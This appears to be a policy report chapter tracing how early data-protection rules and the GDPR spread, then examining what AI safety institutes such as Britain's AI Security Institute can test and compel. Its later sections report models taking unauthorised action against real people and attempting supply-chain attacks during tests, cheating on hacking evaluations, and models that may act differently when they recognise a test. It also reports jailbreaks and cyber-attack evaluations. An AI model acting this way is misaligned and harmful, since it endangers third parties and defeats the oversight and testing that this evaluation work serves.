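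The rule on sending data abroad gave a small country some leverage over foreign companies. In the 1970s the Swedish board refused to let a local authority send personal data to a British company that was going to make health cards, because Britain had no data protection law. France passed its own law in 1978, and in 1989 its regulator used a similar power to stop Fiat from sending employees' records to Italy until the company promised in a contract to protect them as French law required.

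By then the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, had turned the common principles into a treaty. The 1981 convention requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, to collect it fairly and for stated purposes, and to let people see and correct their own data. Members could not block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone, but they could block transfers to countries outside the treaty.

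Britain passed its Data Protection Act in 1984 largely so that it could join the Council of Europe's data protection convention. British companies feared that they would otherwise lose data-processing work. Britain had built the first business computer, but it was adopting rules about computer records that Hesse, Sweden and others had worked out first.

Hesse had between five and six million people and Sweden had about eight million, so foreign companies could have ignored either market. They had influence because they were first with a working law, which other governments could study and copy, and because a treaty then put pressure on countries without one. Their early lead was in making rules, unlike Britain's, which was in building machines.

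### The Brussels effect

The EU backed its data protection rules with a large market. A 1995 directive required member states to block transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies even to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

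Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the GDPR as a main example of what she calls the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because global companies choose to follow them everywhere. In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, Bradford sets out five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large for companies to give up. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. It must also want stricter rules than other countries have, because a company that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy the rest. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than to investors' money, which can. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard worldwide than a different one in each market.

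The last condition determines whether companies apply an EU rule outside the EU. Suppose a social network would spend €30 million a year to run a separate system for Europeans. If applying the rule everywhere would cost it €20 million in lost advertising, it will probably apply the rule everywhere. If the lost advertising would be €200 million, it will run the separate system, and people outside Europe won't benefit from the rule.

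Companies responded differently to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018. Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which kept them outside the regulation's reach. Microsoft sold largely to businesses that wanted to show they complied with the law, while Facebook earned its money from advertising based on personal data. Both companies faced the same European market, so its size alone cannot explain why they responded differently.

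Another objection is that governments may have several reasons to copy European law. Bradford points to companies that already follow the EU's rules abroad and often lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors must bear the same costs. This surely happens, but a government may also want the Commission to decide that its data protection is adequate, which makes it easier for its companies to receive European data. It may be negotiating a trade agreement, or just need a well-drafted text. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 145 countries with data privacy laws by early 2021, and many of them had started from European models before the GDPR existed. The Council of Europe's convention, which countries outside Europe can join, probably deserves some of the credit that people give to the EU's market.

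A country can also copy a law without being willing to enforce it. Even inside the EU, privacy campaigners accused the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies, of acting too slowly. But in 2023 it fined Facebook's parent company €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The United States has not passed a general federal privacy law. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data across the Atlantic, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance law protected Europeans too weakly. Both times the two sides negotiated a replacement. The US government added some safeguards to its surveillance rules in 2022 but did not adopt the European system. The EU had enough leverage to change the behavior of many companies, but much less over the American government.

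Data protection is the strongest evidence that a country can govern an industry without leading it. Most of the companies that had to change their practices under EU rules were American, and Europe had no search engine or social network of comparable size. The EU has since tried a similar approach with its AI Act.

### Conditions for influence

The table scores the four cases on five conditions. Openness means outsiders could read and use the rule or invention. Legal force means a law or regulation backed it. Market size is how much business a company would lose by ignoring it. Common tests are shared procedures for deciding whether a product complies. Committed buyers are customers who had promised or been ordered to buy compliant products.

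| Case | Openness | Legal force | Market size | Common tests | Committed buyers | Influence on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITSEC and the Common Criteria | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Shared method and certificates in many countries |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | None | None | None | None | None | None before 1997 |
| GSM | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | De facto standard in most of the world |
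| Data protection | Strong | Strong | Partial, then strong | None | None | European model for many national laws |

Some of these scores are debatable. ITSEC gets "partial" for openness because governments published the criteria but laboratories kept the evidence confidential. GSM also gets "partial" for openness, because of the patents. Data protection had the support of only a modest market until the EU acted as a whole.

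These cases can't prove what caused the influence, because they were chosen for their outcomes. If agencies in ten other fields also published their criteria, agreed on tests and found committed buyers, but nobody followed them, the table would not include them. ALGOL and OSI, from the earlier history, are two failures of this kind, and both were open to outsiders.

The comparison is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. Data protection spread without common tests or committed buyers, so neither can be necessary for every kind of rule. ALGOL was open but saw little commercial use, so openness can't be sufficient. Secrecy looks like the surest way to have no influence over public standards, but the only case here is GCHQ, which wasn't trying to set any in the 1970s.

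## What can AI safety institutes and national laboratories do, and what can they compel?

Most of the public bodies that test frontier AI can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Governments have given them skilled staff and powerful computers, and some have secret knowledge that companies lack, but few have any legal power over those companies. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. The American government also controlled who could see some new models in 2026, but it used export law and White House requests, and its testing institute has no such power.

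### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. That November, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the government's plan for a permanent body. The institute would test advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It would not be a regulator, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

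The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The founding plan had included tests for bias and effects on democracy. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said when he announced the new name that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

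By its own account, the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in Britain's public research and supercomputing programmes. Unlike the National Research Development Corporation of 1949, it doesn't have to earn any of this back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. In CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talent.

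The institute began in the science and technology department, which the government broke up in 2026, and is now part of the Cabinet Office. Its website did not yet reflect the move on 30 November, when it posted the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Being close to the prime minister helps the institute get its warnings heard in government, but gives it no rights over a company in California.

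The AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers for access. One is a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The institute says this memorandum expands their earlier work together. Such memoranda usually record what both sides intend to do without creating legal duties.

### From access to release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. It starts when the developer grants access, and the developer decides which version the testers can use and for how long. The model normally stays on the developer's servers, and the testers send it requests over a network.

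Testers need different versions of a model to answer different questions. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so to learn what the model can do, they need a copy without those refusals. They need the public version to learn how easily a criminal could get around the refusals. They could learn more from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

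Developers therefore have some good reasons to limit access. The defence think tank RUSI examined the risks in *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, access varied enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, and evaluators and developers had no common framework for granting it. Two institutes can both report that they "tested" a model even if one had the public version for a week and the other had the unrestricted version for a month.

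The British testers check whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can manipulate people, and whether it might escape human control. To test its hacking ability, they have it try to break into a practice network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one exercise with 32 steps, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make every other result less reliable.

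Testers have to repeat each task because models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a model can complete an attack in one attempt out of five. A single attempt would miss the danger four times out of five, but ten independent attempts would give testers an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Even if a model fails 30 times in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its real success rate is below about 10 per cent. A developer that allows only a few days of access limits how many attempts testers can make, and therefore what they can rule out, even if it answers all their questions.

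The developer and parts of the British government see the institute's findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists national security partners and international counterparts as recipients. The public sees only what the institute chooses to publish, and some details of a working attack are too dangerous to publish.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Before OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in 2025, it fixed more than a dozen weaknesses that the institute had found, according to CEPA. No British law required these fixes. If OpenAI had disagreed with the findings, the institute could have warned ministers or the public, but it might then have lost access to the next model.

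The AI Security Institute, unlike the bodies that run the Common Criteria, issues no certificate that buyers could require, and its founding plan ruled out declaring any system "safe". A developer that skips the institute's tests loses some useful advice and perhaps some goodwill, but can still sell to the same customers.

An AI safety institute can test open-weight models most independently, because anyone can download the weights. It needs nobody's permission and can run the models on public computers for as long as it likes. But these tests come too late to affect the release, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models also trail the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

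### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have set up similar bodies, mostly inside existing agencies or universities.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models for security risks; develops standards | None of its own |
| French INESIA | Steered by the defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Coordinates four public bodies, including Inria | None of its own |
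| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes guidance on testing | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal innovation ministry | Funds and conducts research | None |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state research institute | Tests models and studies risks | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI law |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Researches testing methods | None |
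| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models | Can demand information and access; the Commission can restrict models and impose fines |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American equivalent to the British institute. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under that name in August 2024. CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, but it belongs to the department that issues export licences, which may make its requests harder for American developers to refuse than those of the British institute.

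France created INESIA in January 2025 without setting up a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, a testing and measurement laboratory, a government team of data scientists who help regulators, and Inria. Inria contributes research on how to evaluate models and make them safer, much as it researched networks when it was the Plan Calcul's institute. INESIA gives French regulators expert help, but other bodies hold the power to act on its findings.

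Budgets also vary widely. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, which makes its annual funding about a twelfth of the British institute's. South Korea's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry require safety measures for the largest models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly £15,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

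The EU AI Office has much greater powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office can ask a developer for documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million for refusing access.

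These powers come from Europe's market, like those the Commission used against IBM. The office doesn't need to test models better than the British institute does, but it needs enough experts to judge what a developer gives it. A developer can still avoid the office's powers by keeping a model out of Europe, or postpone them by launching elsewhere first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so that law can explain at most part of the European figure.

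### What national laboratories add

To test whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an institute must be able to recognise correct answers, which are secret. Most of a developer's staff cannot legally see them. The British plan of 2023 gave this as a reason for governments to do such tests themselves.

In the United States, the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories hold much of this knowledge. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees that work, began testing Anthropic's model Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. It later worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that distinguishes conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on national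 security risks that included ten of the laboratories.

The laboratories also have powerful computers, including Livermore's El Capitan, which ranked as the world's fastest in November 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. This allows secret work with the model, but it gives the laboratories no say over how OpenAI trains or releases the next one.

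National laboratories once had more influence over the companies that supplied them. In the 1950s Livermore and Los Alamos ordered computers much faster than any on the market, and Remington Rand and IBM designed new machines to meet their requirements. Weapons scientists were among the few customers who needed such speed and could pay for it. Frontier AI developers now have a great many other customers, so even a famous laboratory's order gives it less influence.

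Nuclear secrets are the exception to the laboratories' lack of authority. American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and officials have long held that this covers information private citizens work out for themselves. The government could use that law against a developer whose model gave out real designs. But the power belongs to the department and the courts, and it would not apply to a model's ability to hack banks.

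Britain's Alan Turing Institute has less to bargain with. Universities and a public research council founded it in 2015, and it is now the national institute for data science and AI. It employs many researchers and works on defence projects, but it is a charity, relies heavily on public funding and uses supercomputers that its partners run. Under the 2023 plan, the new safety institute would build on work by the Turing Institute and other organisations on AI's effects on society. In July 2025 Kyle told the Turing Institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that its future funding could depend on this. Its chief executive announced her resignation two months later. The Turing Institute had no leverage over developers comparable to the government's power to redirect its work by threatening its funding.

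### Research without enforcement

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent data and AI research body, examined the British arrangement in a report of 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report found that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. The AI Security Institute's work was also "disconnected from regulatory action", and no other British body had a clear duty to act if it found a serious danger. The report called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access.

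Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made much the same criticism four months later in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The last problem would remain even if every developer shared every model.

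There is a good case for not turning the institute into the regulator. Suppose a developer notices three weeks before a launch that its model sometimes hides what it is doing. The developer might well ask the institute for help if the institute can only give advice. But if the institute could also block the launch or impose a fine, the company's lawyers would want to check every message first, and the engineers might wait until they were certain.

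The two jobs also call for different habits. Researchers need to try methods that may not work and drop them quickly when models change. A regulator has to treat companies alike and defend its decisions in court, so it has reason to keep a test that everyone understands even after better ones exist. A regulator that had designed the test might also be slow to admit the test was poor.

If the institute were separate from the regulator, the regulator would need its own experts, and few people can do this work. Developers might also be less open with the institute if they knew its findings would go straight to the regulator. The benefit of separation would depend on rules about what the institute must pass on and when.

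A research body can have a legal right of access to companies without being the regulator that decides what they may sell. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. The board cannot ground an aircraft type, but it can demand evidence and question witnesses under oath. British ministers have begun to seek powers to inspect AI companies, and they tabled an amendment to obtain them on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

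### When access stops

Even a British right of access would have limits, because most frontier models come from American companies and run on computers that those companies control. In July 2026 Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the best systems. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent.

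Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, explained the difference with the example of the control plane, the software cloud companies use to manage their servers. If a foreign company or its government cut off that software, the machines in a British data centre could become useless without anyone touching them. The researchers want Britain to control the computing it needs for critical functions and to build advanced models jointly with other middle powers, such as Canada and Japan.

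A commercial cut-off on this scale seems unlikely, because a company would lose a lot of money and trust by switching off a large customer. A government order is easier to imagine, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to the University of Surrey. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until officials lifted the controls on 1 July. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

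Export licensing also kept Control Data's fastest computers from French weapons designers in the 1960s, but the French could keep using the machines they already had. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet can lose access to it within hours.

More British-owned computers would not have prevented this, because Anthropic did not publish the models' weights and nobody else could run them. The two weaknesses the Oxford researchers identify need separate remedies. The second, lack of access to the models, matters more to a body whose job is to test them.

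The institute ran into that weakness in September. Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, and not to the British testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official explained the request by saying "Because they’re American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

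The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic appeared to comply. The institute had built good relations with the company through three years of useful work, but those relations influenced Anthropic less than the wishes of the government that had shut down the company's models in June.

The administration reversed its position after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the change on 12 October, and Donald Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to questions about it. American officials may have decided that British testing was too useful to lose, which would be evidence that research standing brings influence, but they have not said so. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the same day that the institute was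 testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Britain had gained no new right of access to future models.

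## What have the institutes changed so far?

AI safety institutes have persuaded developers to fix faults in particular models, and other governments and companies have adopted their testing tools. Britain's institute also helped shape its prime minister's warning about AI in November 2026. No institute that depends on voluntary access has yet produced a binding rule, which would be a stronger effect than any of these because a company that fixes one fault is still free to ignore the next.

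Most of the evidence comes from Britain, partly because its institute has the most money. The American institute, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. That is roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget.

### Weaknesses fixed before release

According to CEPA, the British institute found weaknesses in GPT-5 in 2025 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses that year. Some were universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions.

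The institute's testers tell the developer what they find, and the developer tries to fix it and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, said in The Star that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

These fixes don't make a model secure for good. In the spring of 2026 the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. In an exercise with the security company Grey Swan, it found 62,000 weaknesses in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Fixing a dozen faults in one model probably makes an attack slower and harder, but it is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

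OpenAI might have found some of the GPT-5 weaknesses anyway. Like Anthropic and Google, it has its own safety team, and independent researchers regularly find gaps in all three companies' models. The institute's advantage is probably greatest for biological and chemical weapons, because some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies and know things that a company's testers may not. The number of weaknesses that OpenAI's own testers missed does not seem to be public, and without it the institute's contribution can't be measured. The people who describe these successes also have reasons to like the arrangement. Beaumont was the institute's director, and a Google Public Policy Fellow wrote CEPA's article.

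There is no public sign that OpenAI delayed GPT-5 to make the fixes, although they must have taken some time. A more recent case suggests that a worrying result need not keep a model off the market. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute published a new evaluation of how the model behaved in simulations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra, although in the simulations it had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

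### Inspect and the Trends Report

In the spring of 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, free for anyone to use. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for getting a model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the answers. The procedure can give the model tools, such as a web browser, or involve a long conversation with it. Another model can mark the answers when there are too many for people to read.

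The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for running AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. It has also released optstop, which saves computing power by ending a test once its result is precise enough. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and the tools built on it.

A common tool makes results easier to check. If a laboratory in Tokyo writes a test in Inspect, a company in California can run the same test on its own model and find out why its score differs. Inspect resembles the de facto standards of the mainframe era in this respect, but its users can leave much more easily. Leaving System/360 could mean rewriting hundreds of programs, while a company that stops using Inspect only has to rewrite some tests. Inspect also has no pass mark, so developers can use it to measure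 a dangerous ability in the same way, but each still decides how much of that ability is too much.

Researchers would have had other tools without Inspect. OpenAI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI had released free testing software before 2024. But a company may be reluctant to judge its own models with a competitor's software, so a public body had a better chance of supplying a tool that rivals would share.

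The AI Security Institute's measurements may matter more than its software. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. By then it had tested more than 30 models and found that their abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering were growing quickly, and that safeguards were improving. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gives no example of a decision that changed.

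The institute has repeated similar tests for years, so it can estimate how fast models are improving. One measure is the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make it almost three times as long after a year. By February 2026 the institute had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make it almost six times as long. Two models released that spring then exceeded the faster trend.

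These figures depend heavily on how the institute tests. It has found that giving agents more computing power changes both how difficult a task they can manage and how fast the frontier appears to move. In July 2026 it also reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Ministers should therefore treat the estimate that abilities double every five months as a rough guide. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI, also published a similar measure for software tasks in March 2025.

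The British and American institutes have also tested models together, including an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Such results can influence how urgently governments treat Chinese competition, though nothing suggests that Moonshot changed the model in response. CAISI had already evaluated Chinese models on its own, so Washington would probably have had an estimate without British help. The joint work continued under a new American administration, but two months after the Kimi assessment the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British.

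### The Mythos evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

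The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The challenges range from tasks for people with no security training to tasks for experts. For the harder ones, the institute let each model use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and averaged the results of five runs. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

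A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. The institute's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, therefore simulates a whole attack on a company network, from exploring it to taking it over. Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so the institute expected better results with a higher one.

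Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the small sample matters less for the main finding, that a model could carry out such an attack from start to finish, because one success was enough to show this.

Mythos failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. The institute warned that this failure was not very reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

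The Last Ones was also easier than many real targets. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion is much more useful to a company's security staff than a general warning that the model is dangerous.

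A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

British ministers reacted quickly. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models could increasingly do work that had once required rare expertise. Security experts abroad cited the findings widely. The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach, and CEPA notes that the United States has run a classified process for testing models since June. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, but its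 interest began earlier. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had visited its government the year before.

Anthropic had announced that it would restrict Mythos before the institute's findings came out, so the institute did not cause the restriction. Governments would have heard about the danger from Anthropic anyway, but the company had an interest in making its product sound powerful. The institute could compare Mythos with other companies' models on the same tests and explain what the results left uncertain. Without the institute, governments outside the United States would have had little independent evidence in the first week.

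Some sceptics thought the alarm excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The British institute also found GPT-5.5 to be one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. The sceptics' argument is not conclusive, because a catastrophe might take more than a few weeks to arrive. But the comparison shows how little the institute's results determine what happens next, since Anthropic restricted its model while OpenAI launched one of roughly similar measured ability.

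Tests like these can also do harm. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that testers had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos family, attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account a week later and then made its test systems more secure. The account gave other testers a useful warning, but the incident also gave developers another reason to hesitate before handing over models with their safeguards removed.

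### The international network

In 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presents the change as a commitment to rigorous evidence. It also removed the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names that year. The new name probably made it easier for all the members to stay, because governments that disagree about how far to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it.

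The members' work is practical. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. In February 2026 they set out some points of agreement. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, along with the measurement questions they had not settled.

Differences in how institutes test models can mislead a government. Suppose one institute allows a model 10 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack, and another allows 100 million. The first might report that the model cannot complete the attack and the second that it can, and both would be right. If all the institutes stated their limits in the same way, a minister could see that the reports did not conflict.

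Some of this cooperation would have happened without the network. Britain's institute had already agreed to work with Inria in February 2024 and with its American counterpart that April. The network brings in countries such as Kenya that could not easily arrange a series of separate agreements. But it issues no certificate that buyers could require, so it has much less force than the Common Criteria. No developer is known to have held back a model because of the network's work.

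### The letter of 29 November

The institute has had its most visible effect on the British government. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter saying that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

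Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, in which senior MPs question the prime minister, and had it published that afternoon. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and an offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries. As part of Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", the institute would also publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

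The same announcement mentioned £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Not all of this money is for the institute, and the letter cannot have produced it, because it was already in the Budget.

It is harder to say how much of the rest the letter caused. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he had already given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. In October Narayan set up a task force to protect government computers from attacks that use AI. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that two pilot projects had by then found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date.

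Recent cyberattacks were also pushing Burnham in that direction. The week before, one had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, which also prompted a review of every ministry's cyber defences. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

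*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) prints the exchange in which Burnham, the prime minister, explained his change of tone. He credited the institute, but also conversations with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. His questioner, Liam Byrne, chairs the Commons committee that had published many of the same principles less than two weeks earlier, so Burnham would very likely have said something about AI that day even without the letter.

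The institute probably made the warning stronger and easier to defend. A prime minister can seem to be advertising a company's products if he repeats its fears about AI, or overreacting if he relies on a single cyberattack. Burnham could instead quote his own officials, who had tested the models for three years. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) links his comments to the institute's research on how quickly hacking abilities were growing. This is the kind of authority Haggart and Germain had in mind when they wrote of the power to determine who counts as an expert. But the institute is part of the government, and the prime minister was easier to persuade than a company with a launch date would be.

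### Rules and withheld models

The new Cabinet committee can coordinate ministers but does not itself give them power over developers. In November 2026, three years after the institute began, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the power to stop a dangerous model as missing. If Parliament grants the inspection powers that ministers proposed in October, the institute could fairly claim some credit, since MPs have learned from its work what testing can find and how easily a company can refuse it.

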